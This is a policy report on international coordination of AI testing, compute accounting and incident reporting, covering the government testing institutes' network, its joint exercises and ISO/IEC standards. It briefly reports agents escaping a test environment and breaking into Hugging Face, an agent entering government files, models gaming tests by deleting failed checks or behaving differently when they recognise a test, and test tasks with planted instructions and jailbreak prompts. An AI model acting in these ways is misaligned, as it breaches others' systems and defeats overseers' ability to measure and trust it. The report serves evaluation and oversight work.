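# International coordination on AI testing standards, compute accounting and incident reporting without a comprehensive treaty

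## What can be coordinated without a general AI treaty

No international agreement governs the development of artificial intelligence in general. Governments instead have narrower arrangements, each with one technical purpose: working out how to test an AI model, how to count the computation used to train it, or how to tell other countries when a system has caused damage. A few of these arrangements are legally binding, but most are not. The United States and China, which lead the field, each belong to only some of them. It is unclear whether such arrangements can be useful without a broader agreement. Some of the best evidence comes from older cases in banking, nuclear energy and aviation.

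### Three tasks

A government can run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, to find out whether a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time) could help someone break into a power company's network. The result depends heavily on how the test is set up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that changing the prompts alone can shift a model's score significantly. If a British laboratory gives the model one try at each task, while a Japanese one gives it ten tries and a set of hacking tools, the two will probably report different scores for the same model. Neither government could tell from the scores whether the laboratories disagree about the model or only tested it differently. A test standard makes results comparable by fixing the tasks, the tools, the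 number of tries and the way to report the result. It does not make models safe, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet serve as a certificate of safety.

Compute accounting is the set of rules for adding up training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer might use 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the initial training run and another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the further training that turns the raw model into a product. The total, 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is over the threshold, but the initial run alone is under it. Scholefield and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether to count the further training, and that some would also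 count the computation a model uses once it is in service. Two countries with the same legal threshold could therefore regulate different models.

On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an AI agent (a system that carries out actions on its own) developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June. The agent had reached public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An incident-reporting scheme that records only injury or financial loss might leave this case out, while one that records agents exceeding their limits would include it. Unless governments record the same facts in the same fields, nobody can easily match the Australian case with a similar intrusion elsewhere.

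In a 1982 article on international regimes, the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished problems of collaboration from problems of coordination. In a collaboration problem, each side wants an agreement but does better by cheating on it. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, each side mainly wants to avoid a mismatch, and nobody gains by leaving a convention once it exists. A cap on AI development is a hard collaboration problem, while a rule for counting training compute is much closer to coordination. If Washington and Beijing both published training compute totals under one definition, neither would gain by quietly switching to another, because the purpose of publishing is to let the other side interpret the figure. Either could still publish a false figure, but could no longer explain it as a difference in method.

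Even when all sides would gain from a common test or counting rule, they have to bargain over it, because each will prefer the one that favours its own firms. Incident reporting is harder to coordinate, because the country that reports is embarrassed while everyone else benefits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model in its defence because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. An account of how the agents got out would help every other developer close the same hole, but it would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack.

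### Why a general treaty is not available

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" and that the United States would have no part in it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated this position to the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that no global regulator will secure a prosperous future. But he also said that international bodies should share best practices so that countries can build capacity at home, and he listed the testing of new models with leading laboratories among his government's achievements. Washington has ruled out an international authority over American developers, but countries could adopt a common test method without creating one.

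The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council about fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. But China's support for oversight stops well short of accepting limits on its own development. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) summarised the official view as equal participation and equal benefits, with every country keeping the right to develop AI and none using the technology to maintain hegemony. This view does not rule out slowing down, but it is hard to reconcile with any limit that would take effect while the United States claims to lead "by a lot".

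In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The narrower Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers yet share a comparable interest in restraining AI. Cold War tension and domestic politics also contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure, so the analogy supports caution about comprehensive agreements but doesn't prove that they would fail.

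Most treaty proposals would restrict models above some amount of training compute. In those that Scholefield and colleagues collected, the threshold ranges from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The highest of these matches the threshold at which the EU already imposes extra duties. A government that regards the EU's duties as a burden is unlikely to accept a licensing regime with the same threshold or one up to ten thousand times lower.

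The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding international treaty, but it sets no testing methods, no rules for counting compute and no system for sharing incident reports. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and largely exempts research on unreleased systems. The United States signed it under President Biden, and China took no part in the negotiations.

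AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, held on 23 September. Most of the invited speakers asked for narrow measures. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological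 weapons, along with common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.

The companies have their own reasons to prefer one standard they help write over dozens of national ones, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that governments will follow. Governments at the Security Council meeting held very different positions. Britain spoke of working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), while Russia's deputy representative held that each state should decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, a Chinese-language news report).

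In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a recurring forum for governments. Ma (2025) welcomed both on China's behalf in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. Neither body can make rules, but the panel can supply facts that governments would otherwise dispute, and it has already published an account of the Hugging Face attack.

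### Treaties, standards, networks and understandings

"Without a comprehensive treaty" does not mean without any treaty. The arrangements in play differ in legal force as well as in subject.

| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive treaty | AI development in general | Every state that ratifies it | None exists |
| Narrow treaty | One task | Every state that ratifies it | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
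| Standard | A method or a measure | Nobody, until a law, regulator or contract requires it | The Basel Committee's capital ratios for banks |
| Voluntary network | Joint work among agencies | Nobody; members can leave | The network of government AI testing institutes |
| Bilateral understanding | Whatever two governments choose | The two governments, usually as a political promise | The US–China deal of September 2026 on AI incidents |

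Several of the older models cited for AI coordination rest on narrow treaties. Nuclear inspectors check material accounts under agreements based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and aviation accident investigation goes back to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Aviation is therefore not clear evidence that soft law, meaning commitments that states or firms accept without legal obligation, works on its own. Bank capital rules have no treaty behind them. Supervisors agree on the ratios and then write them into their national rules.

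The network of testing institutes changed its name in December 2025 from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

### The theory of starting small

David Mitrany made the classic case for narrow cooperation in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His theory, which political scientists call functionalism, was that states would never give up their sovereignty in a single constitutional act, but would hand over limited authority for particular tasks, such as running railways or shipping, because those tasks had to be done across borders. He thought the form and membership of each international body should depend on its task. As states got used to working together on one task after another, he expected war to make less sense to them.

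Functionalism is awkward here because Mitrany hoped technical cooperation would grow into something larger, which is what the American government says it fears. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A technical body that presents itself as the beginning of a future regulator may lose the United States for that reason alone.

Mitrany's approach also assumes that the technical part of a problem can be separated from the contest for power, which is often untrue. Hatz summarises work by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing safety know-how about AI agents may well require the same, but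 agreeing on what counts as training compute probably would not, so there is reason to judge the three tasks separately.

In practice, cooperation on separate tasks produces many bodies whose work overlaps, which international lawyers and political scientists call a regime complex. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines this as a network of three or more international regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and potentially troublesome interactions. It describes a spectrum from fragmentation, a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules, to centralisation, which places an issue under a single umbrella body. Proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency are at the centralised end. The paper draws on the history of trade, climate and other regimes to examine the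 disadvantages of each end.

One argument for centralisation is that a single body can be more powerful. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has become so strong that the drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no central body and have at times worked against one another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Taking part in a single body is also cheaper. Poorer states and civil society groups cannot send experts to a dozen forums, and every separate secretariat has to hire from the same small pool of machine-learning specialists.

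However, central bodies are slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force, and AI has changed greatly over a similar length of time. Central bodies can also be fragile, because lobbyists can focus on one institution, and if it fails, everything it coordinates fails with it. Cihon and colleagues also describe a dilemma of breadth against depth, in which an agreement can have wide membership or strict rules but rarely has both. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

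Some of the historical evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Fragmentation allows forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from one UN body to another and then to the WTO over the protests of developing states. But frustrated campaigners also took the landmine ban to a new forum, and they got their treaty. Separate agreements sometimes merge as well, as various trade agreements did into the WTO, though that took decades.

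Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of institutions matters more than the choice between a central body and a patchwork, that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that for now someone should monitor whether the patchwork was organising itself. Their point about breadth and depth has aged best. They observed that the states leading in AI might be the most averse to regulating it globally, and that splitting the subject into separate treaties, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons, might lead those states to accept at least a few. In 2026 a central body with real powers that includes both leading states is not an option, so the practical choice is between a patchwork and nothing.

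The patchwork still has drawbacks, and they are worse for these three tasks because the tasks depend on one another. A compute count often determines which models a government tests. After an incident, investigators use test results to learn what people knew the model could do. If different groups of countries handle each task with different definitions, one group may be unable to use another's results. Cihon and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the problem is geopolitical and that no institutional structure will solve it.

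### Five questions for every arrangement

Names and founding declarations reveal little about how much an arrangement coordinates. Five questions get further.

1. *Who belongs, and do the United States and China both belong?* A standard that only one of them uses may still be worth having, but it cannot make the two countries' figures comparable.
2. *What do the members share?* Methods, test results, incident reports and raw technical data are very different things to hand over, and members usually give up methods most easily.
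3. *What legal force does it have?* The answer may lie outside the arrangement itself, as when a national law adopts a voluntary standard.
4. *Who checks?* Members may report on themselves, review one another, or admit outside inspectors. In AI much of the information sits with private companies, so a government's word may be only as good as its access to them.
5. *What do members leave out for security reasons?* The most useful test of a model's hacking ability is also a guide to hacking with it, and any arrangement that includes rivals has to decide where such material stops.

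## Joint model testing by government AI institutes

In November 2024, officials met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI safety institutes are government offices that test AI models and develop better ways to test them. The members signed a mission statement, and the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). The agenda also covered risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products.

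Each institute still answered only to its own government after the launch, which created no regulator. Within days, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the network would be held back by Britain's apparent retreat from requiring developers to hand over models for testing and by worries about the future of the American institute.

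### One model, three institutes

In the weeks before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model to see whether their results would match. They chose Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They ran it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, while SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The institutes suspected that both were too easy to separate good models, but they were more interested in studying the procedure than in the scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

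| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much text the model could write. A model that hits the limit partway through its reasoning gets no credit. After the teams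 fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score stayed about 1.5 points below the other two.

The American F1 score on SQuAD2.0 was more than nine points above the British one because the American testers had put more work into their prompts, not because of bugs. F1 combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Neither score is wrong, but the American one measures the model with much more help from the prompts. If a law applied to models that scored above 80, this model would be covered based on the American test but not the British or Singaporean ones.

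The American institute also ran MMMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the institute supplied the worked reasoning examples only in English, so some of the gap may come from the test.

### Grading in ten languages

In its next exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led this part. The full test set had about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated them into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model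 graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language graded the same responses by hand.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, without revealing which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English responses were worse than those in several other languages.

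The institutes learned more from the exercise about the grading model than about the models being tested. The grading model disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed about a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway, which the grading model accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and then explained what condition the hair had to be in. The grading model passed this response, but the human grader did not. Errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is.

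Translation also caused problems. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses in the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each country. This makes the test fairer, but countries no longer run exactly the same test. Most languages had a single run and few graders, so a difference of two or three points between languages means little.

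Britain led a smaller strand on hacking skills. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a benchmark France had developed internally, with ten attempts at each task. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software, Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved the time the pilot had lost reconciling results.

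### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network published an exercise on agents to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. All ten members except the United States took part, although the hacking strand used a version of Cybench that the American institute had built.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as email or a banking app. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a web page or file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A few tasks were merely risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

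*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the better agent and 23% for the other, well below the rates in the earlier chat exercise. An agent failed if it did something harmful, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate can therefore reflect either harmful behavior or failure on harmless tasks, and a more capable model might score better without being any more cautious.

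Automatic grading also got worse. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with disagreement usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Members also had to translate computer code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool failed and the agent seemed incompetent. Some agents noticed that their environment was simulated. One applied for a US social security number under an invented identity, while cautioning that such simulations must be used responsibly.

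The hacking tests, which Britain led, are the best evidence so far on which settings matter. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 puzzles, and changed one setting at a time.

- *Choice of benchmark* had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt, the stronger model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode puzzles and a tenth of the Cybench ones.
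- *Temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's score when the testers raised it and left the other's alone. The second model had other settings that already limited its randomness.
- *Token limit*, the amount of text an agent may read and write, made almost no difference between 2.5 and 5 million tokens. This may hold only for weak models, since separate work by the British institute found that larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.
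- *Number of attempts* reduced the uncertainty up to about five tries and very little after that.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the models' scores. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. A reader who saw only the final scores would have attributed all of these failures to the models.

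Singapore and Britain did most of the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every institute's role in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed the lead institutes' framework. Adan and colleagues warn that reports may leave out what the smaller participants did, and that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. Even if they did, an institute that only receives results from another cannot check them for mistakes like the one that lowered Singapore's GSM8K score by six points.

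### A new name and a first set of agreements

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. There they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and names Britain as Network Coordinator. Membership did not change. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

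In February 2026 the network published its first common positions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe it fully enough for others to repeat it. They should decide whether to test the model at its best or in ordinary use, and prompt it accordingly. They should check transcripts even on a small budget, state their uncertainty, report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and take account of different languages and cultures. Several of these points respond to problems the institutes had run into themselves.

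The members could not agree on five questions:

1. Should an evaluation start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm?
2. What should evaluators do first when they lack time and money?
3. How much of a test should they publish, given that some methods could help people reproduce a dangerous capability?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, as opposed to the model alone?

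By July, individual institutes had written papers on three of the five questions. France recommended starting from the decision that a test is meant to inform, Canada argued for openness except on sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets, and Singapore described how to build realistic tests for whole systems. The network has not adopted a common answer to any of the five.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

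The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers tests that a computer program or another model can grade.

Evaluators first write down their objective, such as comparing two models or judging the risk of cyber misuse. They then define what they want to measure, which the guidance calls the construct, precisely enough to limit the claims they can make afterwards.

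Evaluators next check construct validity, which is whether the test measures what they intend it to measure. A multiple-choice quiz about computer security, for example, measures what a model knows about hacking, not whether it can break into a network. Evaluators who borrow a public benchmark should read some of its questions, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model saw the answers during training.

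*Protocol.* The protocol is the full procedure, from the wording of prompts to the scoring. Evaluators should always grade outputs the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose. The American and British institutes could both have followed this guidance and still ended up nine points apart on SQuAD2.0. But each would have had to state its purpose, so readers would have known that the figures describe different things.

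Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by rewording prompts or letting it reason for longer. The most common serious mistake is to refine the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which makes the model look better than it is. The guidance therefore divides the questions into three groups. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for early experiments and 146 for refining the prompts, and keep 50 untouched until the final run.

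This protects against inflated scores, but it leaves few questions to score. A model that gets 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly six points, so a gap as large as the one on SQuAD2.0 could easily be due to chance. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

Evaluators should begin with small runs, keep complete logs, and record the exact version of the model and every setting. When a model does the grading, they should check a sample of its grades against human ones. They should then check whether the tested model cheated, by searching for the answers online or deleting a check that it failed, whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test, and whether the company hosting it served a compressed version that performs worse than the original. Average scores often hide these faults, so the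 network tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs.

### How much of the risk is left inside

The guidance leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. It also excludes six whole types of evaluation.

| Excluded type | What it would tell a government |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and safeguard tests | Whether a determined user can get round the model's refusals |
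| Agent evaluations | What the model does when it can use tools over a long task |
| Expert assessment | Whether it can do specialised work to a professional standard |
| Propensity tests | How likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as ignoring its limits |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search |
| Open-world evaluations | How it copes with messy tasks outside a fixed benchmark |

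This table covers most of what worries governments about frontier models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month as the Seoul meeting, were using tools to carry out a long task and went beyond their limits. In the table, agent and propensity tests cover that behavior. Uplift studies examine whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a pathogen.

That leaves a model's ability to answer set questions, which is useful for screening. If a model does badly on virology questions even after evaluators have tried hard to bring out its knowledge, they have some reason to worry less about it. A high score is a reason to run the harder tests. But screening works least well on the strongest models because they tend to get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, a problem the network warns evaluators of frontier models about.

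The network's joint testing has gone beyond its written guidance. Its pilot would fall within the scope of the guidance, but the Paris exercise mostly tested safeguards and the Vancouver exercise tested agents. The guidance's focus on question-and-answer tests is defensible because new evaluators will probably run these first, and much of the advice applies to agents too. The guidance also refers readers to existing guides on agent testing, including one from METR, an American research group. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

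### No law, no right of access, no China

NAAIMES guidance is not binding, even on the institutes that wrote it. It could gain force if a law or regulator adopted it, or if it fed into formal test standards at bodies such as ISO and IEC. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models already comes close to this by requiring signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The network's document mentions that requirement, but the obligation comes from the code.

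The network also has no power to obtain a model, and all the models it has named in its exercises were open-weight. The American and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, but separately from the network's exercise. The EU is an exception among the members because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Belonging to the network does not give the other nine members this right.

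China is not a member of the network. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute, and the models they have named came from American and French companies. A Chinese laboratory could follow the network's published guidance, but nobody in the network could check whether it had, and China has had no say in the wording. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese membership looks unlikely while the American government describes the network in these terms.

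### Did narrowing the mandate save the network?

The case that the new name helped keep the United States in the body rests mainly on timing. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 joint exercise, but in December it hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name, and in February it published its own announcement of the consensus. The July 2026 guidance builds more on a draft NIST document than on any other source. The United States rejects global governance of AI, yet it has stayed in a body with nine other members, including the European Union, which is easier to understand if the body measures things and makes no rules. NIST justifies American participation entirely by American interests and the quality of the science, which supports this reading. Still, there is no public evidence that the United States would have left under the old name.

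Critics can point out that Adan and colleagues, searching up to October 2026, found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The institutes' joint body initially had risk assessment on its agenda, but its members now cannot agree whether an evaluation should start from a risk. Its guidance uses a hiring tool and a customer-service application as examples, and devotes much more space to building trust in AI than to preventing disasters.

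The name is probably the weaker part of this complaint, because all three exercises put method first and the pilot's organisers said in 2024 that they were not trying to produce safety results. The gap since July 2025 is harder to excuse, because comparing how ten institutes test an agent is clearly measurement, and so the new mandate does not prevent it. The network's next guidance is meant to focus on agents, the subject of the one exercise that the United States missed.

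## Formal AI standards at ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies

China is not in the network of testing institutes, but it has a vote in SC 42, the main international committee that writes AI standards. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies in Geneva, and first met in 2018. According to ISO, it has an American secretariat and an American chair, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, as head of one working group and two British experts as heads of the joint group on testing.

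The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, while China's is a government agency. American participation therefore does not commit the White House to anything, which may partly explain why the work has continued while the two governments agreed on little else. The parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) still listed both countries as voting members in May 2026.

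### How the committee makes a standard

Each country has one member body, such as the British Standards Institution for the UK. In August 2024 SC 42 had 39 participating members, which vote on its drafts, and 26 observers, according to Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The European Union is not a member, though the European Commission can follow the work as a liaison organisation. ISO describes the path of a standard in six stages:

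1. *Proposal.* The participating members vote on whether to start, and at least five must support the project and nominate experts.
2. *Working draft.* A small group of experts writes the text. They act as independent specialists, even though national bodies nominated them.
3. *Committee draft.* The participating members comment, and the group revises the text until they reach consensus.
4. *Enquiry draft.* All ISO members may vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
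5. *Final draft.* The members vote yes or no under the same thresholds. Committees now usually skip this stage.
6. *Publication.*

If all 39 participating members voted on an enquiry draft, 26 would have to approve it. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can block a text alone, though either can delay it at the committee stage, where the aim is consensus.

The default timetable allows 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 months in all, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, took longer. The committee set up an advisory group on AI management systems in October 2019, approved the project plan a year later and published the standard in December 2023.

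Most ISO standards cost money, which Fort criticizes because the system is meant to serve every country. SC 42 itself asked in 2023 for its AI terminology standard to be free.

### What a 42001 certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. It follows the pattern of ISO's older standards on quality and information security. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for it. Staff then assess the risks of each AI system, including its effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to deal with them. An annex lists 38 measures, including recording where data came from and giving people a way to report concerns, and the organisation must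 justify any it leaves out. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

Many organisations then pay an outside certification firm to audit them, since ISO does not issue certificates. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Certification means that an auditor checked a sample of the records and found that the organisation had the required routines and followed them.

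A company can earn the certificate by assessing its risks, recording its decisions and keeping to them, without any of its models having passed a test. Two companies that sell software for finding tumours in X-rays could both be certified, even if one tolerates missing one tumour in fifty and the other one in a thousand. A developer could also certify the division that sells access to its models and leave out the one that trains them, so a buyer has to read what the certificate covers.

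### Testing standards in 2026

SC 42 is writing its standards for testing AI systems as a numbered series, ISO/IEC 42119. This series is at a much earlier stage than the committee's work on management standards.

| Part | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | In final production in June 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | In a working group since April 2025 |
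| 8 | Quality and safety of generative text systems | Working-group draft in June 2026 |

Part 2, which ISO (2025) sells for 159 Swiss francs, applies an older series on software testing to AI. Testers choose methods based on a system's risks. This helps a company plan its tests, but the standard does not specify the settings that would make two laboratories' scores comparable.

In April 2022 the committee agreed to ballot a project on verification and validation, which is now Part 3. Part 3 was still unpublished more than four years later, after a second final draft in 2026. All four parts are technical specifications, a lighter kind of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard.

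Part 8 is closest in subject to the guidance that the testing institutes' network (NAAIMES) published in July 2026, before Part 8 was finished. That guidance does not cover red teaming, and the ISO text on red teaming is still a draft, so neither body has yet published a common method for it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard until a trade rule, a buyer or a law makes it hard to avoid.

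The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers the technical rules that governments impose on products. Under Article 2.4, governments must base these rules on the relevant international standard if one exists, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal. Under Article 2.5, if a rule serves such a goal and follows an international standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise. In 2002 Peru won a case under Article 2.4 against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species even though an international food standard allowed the name for others.

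A standard has this weight only if it comes from a body that every WTO member can join. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a definition of dolphin-safe tuna as an international standard, because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. The same reasoning would probably exclude guidance from NAAIMES, which has ten members, but SC 42's standards have a much stronger claim to be international standards.

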